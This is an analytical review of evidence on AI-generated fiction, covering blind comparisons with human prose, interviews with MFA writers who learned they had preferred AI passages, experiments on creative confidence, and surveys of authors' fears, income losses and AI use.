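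Prose from a fine-tuned model is also cheap to produce. Chakrabarty and colleagues calculated a median cost of $81 per author for fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words, with a range from $25 to $276. The writers in the study would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 covers only computing, though. The researchers did not price the human work needed to plan a novel, guide the model through it in short stretches and edit the result.

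### Objections to the experiment

A 450-word passage can't show whether a writer can build a plot or develop a character over hundreds of pages. Chakrabarty and Dhillon concede this, but reply that a short passage isolates the voice and style that a writer must sustain in any longer work. They add that people already assemble books from short AI-generated passages, and sales of AI-heavy novels support this point. Their argument about voice is only partly right, because sustaining a voice is a separate skill. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence (2025) recalls reading an AI-written book that "page by page" was not terrible, but repeated itself and lost track of its plot.

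Others may object that the writers were imitating someone else, which is rarely what they trained to do. Chakrabarty and Dhillon answer that imitation has been part of learning to write since classical rhetoric, and that young writers do a great deal of it. They cite the novelist Benjamin Nugent, who spent much of his twenties trying to write like George Saunders. But they also admit that MFA writers may not be very good mimics. The models also had far more to learn from. Each fine-tuned model had trained on an author's available books, on average 583 times as much text as the brief contained, while the writers had only the brief and what they remembered from their own reading. The style result therefore mainly shows that a model trained on one author's books imitates that author better than a talented writer without such specialised training. The quality result is harder to explain this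 way, because the readers who judged quality did not see the original and had no reason to reward imitation, although none of the writers were working in their own voice.

The writers were also early in their careers, aged 25 to 35. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that this made the test conservative, since AI that can match the best emerging talent should threaten average writers even more. That argument is reasonable for average writers but doesn't cover established novelists. The researchers never compared the quality of AI passages with that of the originals, because readers might have recognised a published passage or found it online, so the experiment doesn't show that a fine-tuned model writes better than Margaret Atwood. Chakrabarty and colleagues do cite a report in The New Yorker in which accomplished novelists struggled to tell fine-tuned imitations from human writing, though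 failing to spot an imitation is different from preferring it. The writers were also paid, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that a fee might not bring out a writer's best work.

The most serious objection is that a published author had already invented the characters, events and often the images, and the outlines kept many of them. In the passage from Colson Whitehead's *The Underground Railroad*, the original, one human imitation and the fine-tuned version all contain the phrase "murder, theft, and cruelty", presumably because it was in the outline. Chakrabarty and Dhillon reply that the same content can become very different literature depending on the words, syntax and narrative voice. This is true, and the outline helped both sides. But the contest did not test how well either side could decide what is worth writing about, which is a large part of a fiction writer's skill.

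A model given the content of an original passage might also draw on memorised text from it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on an author's books can make it reproduce memorised text from books outside the fine-tuning set. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked for this and found little copying. In the passage with the most overlap, an imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro, about 10% of the words matched phrases in his books, and five of the 30 passages had no matching phrases. Memorisation could still have helped in ways that a search for matching phrases would miss.

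### Blind tests of newer models

The contest used models from 2024. Later tests use better models, but most use general readers as judges, and none repeats the comparison with a panel of judges with MFA training.

In August 2025, Lawrence and three other established fantasy authors each wrote a story of about 350 words, and ChatGPT, running GPT-5, wrote four of the same length on the same subject, according to *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*. Readers of Lawrence's blog could not reliably tell which stories were human, and they preferred the AI ones, PC Gamer reported in *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. Lawrence, who wrote "I hate that AI can do this", cautioned in *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* that these authors mostly write long series and that AI does best at very short fiction. The essay *AIs can beat human fiction writers* is blunter and blames the result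 mainly on the weakness of the professionals' stories.

The New York Times ran a much larger test in March 2026. It showed readers five pairs of short passages, each with one by a well-known writer and one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. More than 86,000 people took part, and 54% preferred the AI text, as Chakrabarty and colleagues report. An extract from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian* split readers evenly, according to *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*. Claude was given the human passage and wrote its own version of it, so it had even more content to work from than the models in the 2024 contest. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) adds that Claude also chose the human passages and that some of them were not especially good.

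The newspaper's result doesn't show that AI prose has improved, because general readers had already preferred prompted passages by the 2024 models on quality 57% of the time, and the two tests used different passages, readers and questions. With 86,000 participants, the 54% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the quiz had only five pairs of passages, and a different five could easily have produced a different winner.

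Smaller studies had similar results but add little evidence. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026), 20 people rated two stories by GPT-4o slightly higher than one by the Italian novelist Alberto Moravia. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), a professional screenwriter compared scripts for short dramas and preferred the AI version to the human original in 9 of 15 pairs. Random choices would favor AI at least nine times in about 30% of such tests, so this is weak evidence of a preference. It does suggest that the screenwriter didn't find the AI scripts obviously worse.

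### Whole stories and labels

Complete stories are a better test of fiction than extracts because they need a beginning and an ending. In a study published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about who had written the story, sometimes giving a false answer, to separate the effect of the text from the effect of readers' beliefs about its source. MITSMR Middle East reports that readers often rated the AI stories more highly but still valued human authorship more. Three stories of each kind are too few to represent all human and AI fiction.

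It is uncertain how much labelling a story as AI-written affects readers' opinions of it. University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) describes research in which people found identical writing less authentic and less enjoyable if they believed AI had helped. *Know Your Author* (2026), with about 250 readers of short fiction, found no reliable difference. Stories with a human label averaged 4.72 on its overall scale, those with an AI label 4.52 and those with no label 4.37. The study might have missed a small penalty for the AI label but would probably have detected a large one. Blind results may therefore be a reasonable guide to what some readers will enjoy even when they know the source, though not necessarily to what they will buy.

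### Longer texts

Very few blind tests use more than a few pages of text, and the closest substitute for a test of novels is a test of translations. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) gave 15 avid readers excerpts of about 8,000 words, or 30 book pages, from French, Polish and Japanese novels. Each reader compared a professional English translation with an AI one. After reading both versions straight through, they preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, a margin that could be due to chance. When they compared the two closely, they showed a clear preference for the human version, choosing it 522 times out of 772 (68%). They still had trouble telling which version was the AI's.

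This suggests that skilled human prose may keep an advantage in longer passages, and that readers notice it more when they slow down. The finding could also reflect problems specific to translation, such as misread idioms. The novelists had already supplied the plot, characters and structure, so the comparison can't show whether AI could have invented them.

There is also evidence that AI handles structure differently from human authors. The researchers behind StoryScope turned 10,272 human-written stories into prompts and had five models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write new stories from them. The tool distinguishes the two groups by narrative features such as the number of subplots, according to 404 Media's *AI fiction is easy to detect because its stupid and bad*. Passages of 450 words are too short to reveal most such differences. But the researchers did not ask readers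 which stories they preferred, and many readers may not mind fewer subplots.

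## What writers said after learning they had preferred AI prose

The 28 writers who judged each other's passages didn't know at the time which ones came from AI. A few weeks later, Chakrabarty and Dhillon told them and asked how they felt about their choices. The 21 who agreed to an interview had to explain why they had praised AI prose and why other readers had preferred it to theirs.

### What the writers saw before the interview

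A few days before the interview, each writer received a spreadsheet of fifteen pairs of passages. It listed one judge's preference and reasons for each pair, with space for the writer to agree, disagree or partly agree. In ten pairs, the judge had preferred an AI passage to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred an AI passage to one by another writer in the study. The researchers drew the pairs at random from those in which the judge had preferred the AI passage, and included passages from both prompted and fine-tuned models.

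Chakrabarty conducted all the interviews by video. The first questions covered the writer's past use of technology, their views on AI and their first reaction to the results. Next, Chakrabarty read the writer's own explanations back to them. A writer who had praised a passage for its vivid imagery, for example, had to say what it meant that a machine had produced it. Later questions covered the writer's sense of identity, their confidence as a judge and the future of writing. The researchers coded the transcripts line by line and grouped the codes into themes, settling disagreements by discussion.

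### How they explained their choices

Some writers questioned the standards they had used. One realised they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that they had chosen easy prose over something newer. Another thought short passages without context favour whatever seems smoother at first. These explanations may be partly hindsight, because trained readers had often given more demanding reasons than readability when they made their choices. One preferred the fine-tuned imitation of Marilynne Robinson because the rhythm of a sentence's short parallel clauses gave it an "image-after-image punchiness".

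Others contrasted how people and machines write. One said AI can "put out something that's super polished on the first attempt", while their own work took many revisions. Another said they had been short of time and treated the task as paid labour, whereas the model was just "detecting patterns and spitting out output". The researchers had set no deadline, so the pressure presumably came from the writer's other commitments. This may explain why the writer's passage was weak, but not why readers admired the AI passage that beat it.

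One writer offered a third, technical explanation, reasoning that a model trained on an immense amount of an author's work would naturally pick up the patterns of grammar and structure that the writer had then praised. This is broadly right for the fine-tuned models. It also makes the loss easier to accept, because it attributes the AI's success to access to data rather than better craft.

Many reactions were emotional. "A little upset. A little humbled, but mostly upset," one writer said, calling the experience "deeply distressing". Another described a "chilled feeling" and found it frightening that AI had written the passages entirely on its own.

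Some writers changed their minds about what AI can do. One had "always had faith that we would be able to discern something human". Another had often heard that AI only recycles clichés, but now thought that, at least line by line, it resembled "a competent writer who is sometimes kind of funny and understands irony". This writer concluded that people should be more wary of AI because it was a greater threat than they expected.

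### What happened to confidence, expertise and purpose

Chakrabarty and Dhillon describe three effects on the writers' identity. The first is a loss of aesthetic confidence. One writer, who often edits school essays and considered themselves "pretty good at identifying AI-generated essays", found the fine-tuned passages "surprising and frightening". Another had "never thought a machine would be capable of style". A third thought ordinary AI text had no style of its own and still felt able to recognise it, but said the fine-tuned passages were different.

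The writers may have concluded too much from the results. The experiment never asked them which passage came from AI, so they might still have recognized the AI passages they preferred as AI. The trained readers had also rejected most of the passages produced by prompting, so they still mostly preferred human prose to the typical chatbot prose of the time.

The second effect was that some writers doubted their own expertise. One had felt confident imitating Roxane Gay, whom they admire, but now asked whether their writing would "ever be to that level" and resolved to pay more attention to sentence structure. Another reread their own work, looking for something a model couldn't mimic. For a third, the problem was closer to disloyalty than to lack of skill. "You want to always be picking the person," said this writer, who was more disappointed by their own choices of AI than by other people's.

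The established novelist Vauhini Vara had a similar experience outside the study. In Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, she recalls persuading Chakrabarty to let her compete with a model trained on her books. Even the novelist Karan Mahajan, a friend who has known her work for decades, could not tell her passages from the model's. She had made her friends' task harder by deliberately including some passages that she thought might pass for AI. Vara was fascinated as well as horrified. She prides herself on doing something new in every book, and she said the model's ability to imitate a novel she had not yet published "hurt my sense of my own originality." She expects the result to make her more critical as she revises the novel.

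Third, several writers changed their view of what writing is for, placing less weight on polished prose and more on the process of writing, the intention behind it and the human experience it draws on. One accepted that AI might suit people who write "to try to publish to make money", but said "it eliminates what writing gives you". Another said literature should offer catharsis and new ways of understanding the world. A third thought creative writing needs an insight "where something completely new is produced", and doubted that a model trained on past work could supply one.

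### Discovery or defence

These writers may have realized that they had always valued process and intention, or they may have changed their criteria because AI had done well. The timing makes the second explanation plausible, since they had agreed to judge the prose on its quality and stressed process and intention after learning that they had preferred the AI's.

Experiments show that people make such adjustments. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) describes research by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin. About 800 people read an article on either advances in AI or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential twenty attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that machines seem to lack, such as personality, morality and relationships. *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026)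 summarises ten studies of people who see competition between humans and AI as one side's gain and the other's loss. These people see AI as a greater threat to human identity, and respond by denying its competence or refusing to identify with it. The effect was stronger when AI was superior.

The writers' reactions only partly fit this pattern. Many of them admitted that AI wrote well rather than denying its competence. Some gave polished prose less importance, whereas Santoro and Monin's participants didn't downgrade the abilities that people share with AI, such as logic and language. A comforting belief may also still be true. The experiments show that news about AI changes what people emphasise, but not that the new emphasis is mistaken.

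Before AI, good prose always came from somebody who had worked on it, so writers could value both the process and the product and seldom had to choose between them. Now that AI can produce good prose without that work, a writer who decides that the process mattered most may have discovered something about their own values.

Two studies provide independent evidence that people value the creative process. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), participants felt less authentic and less connected to creative work they had made with AI than to work they had made alone. They also felt more guilt and shame, and had less intrinsic motivation (the wish to do something for its own sake). *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?* reports an experiment with 225 university students, in which ChatGPT improved their performance on a creative writing task but made the experience worse. Neither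 study relied on telling participants that AI had outperformed them, so wounded pride is a less likely explanation for the results.

However, AI doesn't take the rewards of writing away from every writer. In The Yale Review's *How LLMs Set My Fiction Free*, an author of seven books says that a novel had stalled and the craft no longer felt like experimenting until AI "made it fun again".

Some claims in the writers' new account of value have better support than others. The most secure is that writing is worth doing for the writer's own sake, which would hold even if AI wrote better than everyone. But it gives readers no reason to buy the result. The claim that only people can produce something truly new is a prediction about AI, and the contest couldn't test it because the outlines came from published books. If the writers made that claim mainly to protect themselves, they may have to revise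 their account again as models improve.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon's interviews can't show how much of the change was defensive. To measure this, the researchers would have needed to ask the writers what they valued before revealing the results, and to ask the same question of similar writers who never saw the results.

### Whether this was an identity crisis

Chakrabarty and Dhillon write that the discovery "triggered an identity crisis". They quote three writers under that heading and nine across all three effects on identity. The quotations show that some writers were badly shaken, but Chakrabarty and Dhillon don't say how many of the 21 felt each effect.

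The spreadsheet gave the writers a distorted picture of how they had done, and it would have unsettled almost anyone. It contained only pairs that AI had won, and each entry recorded one judge's opinion, which other judges of the same pair may not have shared. Even a writer whose passages had won most of their comparisons could receive a list of ten defeats. The writers had produced only about five passages each on average, so many must have seen the same passage lose more than once.

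The questions also steered the answers. Chakrabarty asked writers, "Has this affected your confidence in your ability to evaluate writing?" and, in other questions, what the discovery meant for their sense of themselves as people who recognise good writing. The themes of confidence and identity that the researchers then found are unsurprising. Writers may also find it awkward to tell the person who ran the experiment that its result doesn't matter. The reports of shock are more convincing, because Chakrabarty first asked an open question about the writers' initial thoughts.

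The seven writers who weren't interviewed may have been too upset to talk, too busy or unconcerned, so their absence could have skewed the findings in either direction. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also say that some writers refused to work with them because they are AI researchers. The interviews therefore probably under-represent the writers most hostile to AI, who might have been angrier about the results or quicker to reject them.

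The lack of a comparison group is a more serious limitation. Reading ten explanations of why someone else's passage was better than yours is unpleasant whether a person or an AI wrote it. If the researchers had told some writers that they had lost to a fellow student, they could have separated the effect of losing to AI from the effect of losing. They also interviewed each writer only once, so nobody knows whether the doubts lasted a week or changed how anyone writes.

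None of the writers quoted in the paper spoke of giving up writing. One wanted to "put that energy back into writing something that isn't AI generated". The writer who had never thought a machine could have style still doubted that AI would end creative writing as a job, because readers like a book to have a named author. These interviews are good evidence of what Petriglieri calls identity threat, since several writers clearly saw the result as a sign of harm to something they valued. A single interview can't establish the deeper and more lasting disturbance that "crisis" implies.

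### Experiments on comparison with AI

The interviews had no comparison groups. Controlled experiments can provide them, but the available experiments tested students, online participants and people in other creative jobs rather than professional authors.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (Reich and Teeny, 2025), the largest set of experiments, found that comparison with AI can make people more confident. Its seven main and four supplementary experiments had 6,801 participants in total. Participants saw a joke, drawing, poem, story or cartoon caption labeled as the work of either generative AI or another survey participant, then rated how confident they were that they could do better. Everyone in a given comparison saw the same work, so only the label differed.

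People were more confident when they believed AI had made the work. The difference was 0.27 standard deviations for a joke, 0.49 for a poem (in fact by Robert Frost) and 0.67 for a story. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. After reading a story labelled as AI, 23.5% of people accepted an offer to write their own, compared with 14.5% of those who thought a person had written the story. There was no group that read nothing, so it is unclear whether the AI label raised confidence, the human label lowered it, or both.

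In the cartoon experiment, participants who believed AI had written the first caption rated their own captions as funnier, but independent judges saw no difference.

Reich and Teeny's explanation helps to reconcile these results with the writers' distress. They argue that participants felt more confident because they assumed AI was bad at creative work. This boost in confidence disappeared for a factual paragraph about rain, which participants thought AI could write as well as a person. In two supplementary experiments, people were less confident when the researchers described the AI as more authentic or emotionally deep. The debriefing took away the same comforting assumption by showing writers that they and other readers had preferred AI prose.

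The quality of the work mattered too. In another experiment, Reich and Teeny showed participants either a weak or a strong caption, labelled as written by a human or by AI. The strong caption lowered participants' confidence by 0.85 standard deviations, while the AI label raised it by only 0.24. If professional authors react the same way, reading a good AI passage should lower their confidence more than learning that AI wrote it raises it. They may react differently, because being good at writing matters more to them than to survey participants paid $0.20 a minute.

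Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, came closer to testing what happens when creative people watch AI do their job. They had 476 people design simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent. The participants included 180 people in creative occupations, 59 of them content creators, though the researchers did not recruit anyone as an author. In the first study, whose participants were amateurs, two-thirds watched an AI design a game on its own between their own attempts. The professionals followed largely the same procedure.

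Amateurs expected their own games to sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals expected 17 cents more. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game. Buyers paid more for the AI's games, even when they knew who had designed each one. The professionals' larger error resembles the writers' surprise, but the professionals misjudged their own performance at designing games, not their ability to recognise AI work.

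After watching the AI, participants were less proud of their next game (by 0.14 standard deviations) and would pay less to have it posted on a public website (by 0.13). Both effects are small and barely statistically significant. Their games became more fun, creative and polished. Their enjoyment of designing did not change significantly, nor did the amount they would pay to do the task instead of skipping it. This gives some support to the writers who said the value of writing lies in the process, because people still enjoyed the work after seeing a machine do it better. But most participants in the first study finished the whole session in under an hour, and nobody had spent years building an identity around designing these games.

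OwnYourAI's *Being Human in the Age of Superhuman AI* summarises research in which participants lost a visual reasoning game to what they believed was an AI. Losing reduced their confidence at that task but had no direct effect on their general belief in their own abilities. If writing works the same way, a writer could lose confidence in imitating other authors without losing it in their own stories. But losing confidence only in writing could still be serious for someone whose identity depends on it.

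Other experiments measure confidence after people use AI, which is different from competing with it. In *The Neurophysiological Paradox of AI-Induced Frustration*, creative self-efficacy fell by 0.61 to 0.66 standard deviations on the reported questions after people created something with AI, but did not change significantly in a control group. *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026) found that confidence fell in all five participants who received AI-written sentences, by an average of 5.7 points. The researchers suggest that these participants may have compared themselves with the AI's sentences and felt inferior. The whole experiment had only 13 participants, so this explanation is little more than a hypothesis.

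How people work with AI may matter as much as how well it writes. *The influence of generative artificial intelligence on creative cognition of design students* describes an earlier experiment in which people either wrote poems with AI or only edited poems it had written. Those who wrote with AI scored 4.62 on creative self-efficacy, compared with 3.74 for those who only edited, and experts also judged their poems more creative.

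## Surveys of writers: fear, lost income and use of AI

Most participants in the confidence experiments don't write for a living, but surveys have reached hundreds of working authors. The survey results are easy to misread, because authors who fear being replaced may not have lost income, and researchers may not have measured the losses that authors report.

### Fear of being replaced

Between February and May 2025, the Cambridge researcher Clementine Collett surveyed 258 published novelists in Britain and 74 literary agents and publishing staff. *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025) reports that 51% of the novelists thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, and 85% expected it to lower their future income. Nine in ten of the novelists had traditional publishers, according to the University of Cambridge's summary, *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely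 to replace their work entirely*, which doesn't explain how Collett found them. The 51% figure has no time limit, so it may include both novelists who expect to be replaced within five years and others who are thinking of the distant future.

All 332 respondents also rated how threatened different kinds of author were. Romance authors were considered "extremely threatened" by 66% of respondents, thriller authors by 61% and crime authors by 60%. Respondents saw literary fiction as least at risk. These ratings are partly guesses about other people's markets, and they only partly match the sales study, in which revenue per book fell steeply for mysteries and thrillers but much less for general romance.

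In focus groups, interviews and a forum in Cambridge, novelists described harms other than being replaced by AI. Some had found books they hadn't written under their names on Amazon. Others had received bad reviews that mixed up characters' names, and took this as a sign that AI had written the reviews. Some worried that readers would suspect them of using AI. A few predictions were more hopeful, including one of a boom in experimental fiction as writers try to prove they are human. The historical novelist Stephen May feared that AI would remove the "friction" and "pain" that a first draft needs. Few respondents opposed AI altogether, and 80% agreed that it benefits parts of society.

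Older surveys also found widespread worry, though they asked different questions. In 2023, 69% of more than 1,700 American authors thought generative AI threatened their careers (Authors Guild, *Survey Reveals 90 Percent of Writers Believe Authors Should Be Compensated*). In January 2024, the Society of Authors, a British trade union, found that 65% of fiction writers expected AI to reduce their future income from creative work (European Writers' Council, *SoA Survey UK*, 2024). In a survey of 419 members of the Australian Society of Authors in November and December 2024, 70% thought it at least possible that AI would replace or substantially reduce some of their current paid work (Liang, Barrington and colleagues, *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI*, 2025).

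The surveys in the three countries asked different questions, so their results of 69%, 65% and 70% don't show that fear was equally common in each. It is much easier to agree that AI might take some of your work than that it threatens your career. The two British surveys asked more similar questions about future income, and the share expecting a fall was 20 percentage points higher in 2025. Fear may well have grown, but the two surveys reached different people, which could partly explain the gap.

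### Reported losses of income

In Collett's survey, 39% of novelists said generative AI had already reduced their income, which includes earnings from work other than novels. Collett says in the University of Cambridge's summary that the freelance work most authors rely on, such as copywriting and translation, is "rapidly drying up". Novelists also blamed competition from AI-generated books and from imitations sold under real authors' names.

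A similar share of freelancers reported losses in a survey by Josh Bernoff, who writes about business books, and the American agency Gotham Ghostwriters. In *A.I. and the Writing Profession* (Bernoff, 2025), 40% of 806 freelancers and staff of small agencies thought AI had reduced their income, while 7% thought it had increased it. The question covered copywriters, journalists, ghostwriters and other writing professionals but not fiction authors, so the two figures describe different occupations.

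Far fewer authors reported losses in Australia. Asked "Have you lost job opportunities due to generative AI?", only 7% were certain they had, or 25% if the 18% who thought it possible are included. Another 31% thought it unlikely, 21% said they definitely had not, and 23% were unsure. Liang and colleagues also found that only 1% were certain a client had offered them less because the author might use AI. The Australians answered a few months before the British novelists, and a question about job opportunities would not capture lost book sales.

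Comics makers show a similar pattern. At a discussion organised by the Institute for the Future of Work, a participant described research in which 12% of comics makers said they had lost work to AI and another 24% suspected they had. The institute's *AI, Copyright, and the Future of the Novel* (2026) adds that the lost work was usually the freelance jobs that paid for their comics. The participant warned that only people with other means of support might be left making art.

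Translators and illustrators reported losses earlier. By January 2024, 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators in the Society of Authors survey had lost work to generative AI. In a separate 2026 survey by the Association of Illustrators, 46% of illustrators had lost work because a client chose AI, according to the Chinese newspaper 新京报 in *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026). That was higher than the year before, according to The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds*. Illustrators and translators work largely on commission and may hear from a client who has switched to AI. Novelists seldom learn why a reader bought somebody else's book, so their reports of lost sales are probably less reliable than their reports of lost freelance work.

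### Measured losses of income

None of these surveys compared what authors earned before and after AI arrived, so they can't show how much income authors lost. Freelancers in Bernoff's survey could say only whether AI had reduced their income, increased it or made no difference, so someone who lost one small job was counted the same as someone who lost nearly all their income.

Other surveys ask authors what they earn. The 2022 British survey by Thomas and colleagues, which the research centre CREATe released, followed waves in 2006, 2014 and 2018. In the United States, full-time authors had a median income of $23,329 from writing and related work in 2022, according to preliminary figures from the Authors Guild. These figures provide a baseline from before ChatGPT could have had much effect. British authors' earnings were already falling, so researchers would need to show that any later fall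 was steeper than the earlier trend before blaming AI for it. The sales study found lower revenue per book but did not measure authors' incomes.

Numbers from campaigns need particular care. The Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?*, part of a British campaign against unregulated AI, reports that members' income was "down by 142%" in a year. Income can't fall by more than 100% unless it becomes negative. The photographers may have lost a lot of income, but this figure can't show how much.

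### How many authors use AI

Estimates of the share of authors who use AI range from less than a fifth to nearly half, and estimates for other professional writers are higher still. *How Authors Are Thinking About AI*, a survey of 1,229 authors by the book-promotion company BookBub, found that 45% used generative AI, 48% didn't and had no plans to, and 7% might in future. The page has no date, but Holloway (2025) covered it in May 2025 in *BookBub Survey Finds Indie Authors Divided on AI Use*.

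| Survey | Who answered | Date | Share using AI | What counted as use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild | Over 1,700 authors, US | 2023 | 23% | Generative AI in the writing process |
| Liang and colleagues | 419 authors and illustrators, Australia | Late 2024 | 18% | Any use in professional work |
| Collett | 258 novelists, UK | Early 2025 | 33% | Any answer except "never" |
| BookBub | 1,229 authors, mostly self-published | By May 2025 | 45% | Current use to assist their work |
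| Bernoff, fiction | 291 fiction authors | Published November 2025 | 42% | At least "sometimes" |
| Bernoff, other writing | 1,190 writers and editors | Published November 2025 | 61% | At least "sometimes" |

Much of the variation probably comes from who answered. In BookBub's sample, 69% of authors had only self-published and 59% wrote romance, while Collett's novelists mostly had traditional publishers. Self-published authors have to do or pay for their own marketing, and creating marketing material was one of the most common uses of AI in BookBub's survey. *AI, copyright, and creativity* (Buckley, 2025) reports that Collett has also described online groups whose members exchange advice on prompts and models. A survey that reached more of these groups would presumably show more use of AI.

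The two surveys also count AI users differently. Bernoff asked how often people used AI tools for writing, editing or research, and counted those who answered "rarely" as nonusers. Including them, as Collett's figure does, raises the share of fiction authors who use AI from 42% to 51%, so the gap between the two surveys is larger than the table suggests. Bernoff's question also covered "AI tools" in general, and respondents named tools including the grammar checker Grammarly and the transcription service Otter.ai. Some authors may count these as AI in one survey and forget them in another.

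Very few authors in any of these surveys said they let AI write publishable text. About 20% of Collett's novelists used it to find information, and 8% used it to edit text they had written without it. Of the same novelists, 97% felt "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels and 87% about it writing short sections, compared with 43% for editing and 30% for looking up facts. Only 75 of the Australians had used AI at work, and a quarter of those had used it to help with writing. In Bernoff's survey, 11% of the fiction authors who used AI published its text without significant editing, which is about 13 people out of 291.

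These low figures may understate how much published fiction contains AI text. Even in an anonymous survey, authors have reason to hide a practice that many of their colleagues despise. In the sales study, the detector flagged some AI text in 37% of self-published genre novels. That figure is only roughly comparable with the survey results, because one prolific author can publish dozens of books and some of the flags are probably false.

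The 2025 figures are probably also out of date. The share of Americans who never use AI to write fell from 60% to 51% in about a year, according to YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* No comparable trend is available for authors. Gotham Ghostwriters is recruiting writers for a second edition of Bernoff's survey, according to its *AI and the Writing Profession*, but the results are not due until early 2027. Holloway's *AI Survey Reveals Deep Divide Among Writers* announces the new edition but takes all its figures from the old one. It reports that 92% of AI users felt more productive and 59% thought their work had improved, but those figures cover only the most advanced users. Among all users outside fiction, the figures were 74% and 43%.

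### What authors tell readers

In BookBub's survey, 74% of authors who used AI did not disclose this to readers. They made up about a third of all respondents. The question covered any use of AI, most commonly research (81% of users), so the figure doesn't show how many sold AI-written novels without telling readers. One author saw nothing to disclose because they used AI for social media posts, research and schedules, not to write. Another thought it was "no one's business" and compared AI to a ghostwriter, whom many authors don't disclose either.

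Writers are more likely to support labels for AI-generated work than for work made with AI's help. In Bernoff's survey of writers outside fiction, 82% agreed that "AI-generated content" should always carry a label, but only 60% said the same of content generated "with the aid of AI". With the change in wording, agreement fell only from 97% to 91% among nonusers, but from 55% to 25% among the most advanced users. Many of these advanced users seem to regard their own work as AI-assisted and labels as meant for other people's work. In the Authors Guild's 2023 survey, 91% of respondents wanted readers to know when AI had created all or part of a work, but they may disagree about how much help makes AI the creator of "part" of a book.

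### Who answers and who pays

None of these surveys is known to have used a random sample of authors, and no complete list of authors exists to draw one from. The Society of Authors sent its 2024 survey to 12,500 members and to other authors, and received 787 responses, according to Theatre Full Stop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators losing*. At most about 6% of members replied, and those who had lost work to AI may well be overrepresented. The Australian Society of Authors encouraged its members to take part and offered three prizes of $200, which may have attracted some people without strong views but can't make a voluntary sample representative.

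Bernoff's survey reached writers through organisations that shared it with their networks, including associations of ghostwriters and speechwriters, publishing companies and marketing newsletters. Business writers are therefore probably overrepresented, which would raise the figure for AI use. Scores for use clustered around two points, no use and moderate use. The profession may really be divided this way, or those in between may have been less interested in a survey about AI.

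The organisations behind the surveys have interests of their own. The Authors Guild wrote that its results "will help us frame the issues concretely" in its campaigning. Evidence of fear and loss helps authors' organisations argue for payment and regulation. Gotham Ghostwriters sells the services of professional writers, so its business depends on clients continuing to pay for them. Bernoff calls the agency "my financial sponsor" in the IBPA article *What's really happening with AI and writers*. After the survey, Gotham Ghostwriters' *Emerging Divide Between AI Users and Nonusers Creates Opportunity* (2025) presented the divide as good news for people who hire writers. Bernoff's report recommends that companies train writers to use AI and warns them against cutting staff, which suits the agency's business.

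Sponsors can influence a survey without falsifying anything, by choosing which questions to ask, who hears about the survey and which result goes in the headline. For example, Liang and colleagues' main findings include the 70% who thought it at least possible that AI would take some of their work, but leave out the 7% who were certain they had already lost opportunities.

### Whether AI users are more hopeful

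Writers who use AI are much more positive about it than those who don't. In Bernoff's survey, 61% of the fiction authors who used AI thought it was a positive force for the writing profession, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Only 9% of the users had considered giving up their careers because of AI, compared with 26% of nonusers. Outside fiction, the most advanced users were about as likely as nonusers to have considered giving up (22% and 24%). Even among those advanced users, 51% expected opportunities for professional writers to shrink over the next five years, compared with 82% of nonusers.

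Bernoff combined the answers into one score for use and another for attitude, and found a correlation of 0.7. This means that use accounts statistically for about half of the variation in attitudes (0.7 squared is 0.49). That link is strong for a survey, but too weak to support Bernoff's claim that writers' feelings depend "almost entirely" on how much they use AI. The correlation also doesn't show whether the use or the attitude came first.

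Using AI could reduce writers' fear of it. One author in BookBub's survey wrote, "The more I play with AI, the less fearful I am." But many writers probably formed their attitude before deciding whether to use AI, since 84% of BookBub's nonusers said they avoided it because they thought it was unethical. Trying a chatbot might teach these authors what it can do without changing their view of how companies trained it.

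The same problem affects Bernoff's income figures, which exclude fiction authors. Advanced users had a median income of $120,100, compared with $73,400 for nonusers, and the report concludes that writers who don't use AI risk "being left behind". The two groups were similar in age, gender and working hours, but not in occupation. Advanced users made up 26% of content marketers, 6% of journalists and 2% of copy editors. If marketing pays better than copy editing, AI users would earn more on average even if AI had no effect on pay. Occasional users also earned slightly more ($101,200) than people who used AI for three to five tasks a week ($100,000), which is hard to explain if more use brings more income.

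Following the same writers over several years would help to show whether their use of AI or their outlook changes first. Gotham Ghostwriters has promised "longitudinal data" from the new edition of its survey, *AI and the Writing Profession Survey 2026* (2026), but anyone with the link can respond. Unless the analysis matches people who answered both editions, any change could reflect a difference in who replied. Even with matched responses, a third factor, such as a new job, might lead a writer both to take up AI and to become more optimistic.

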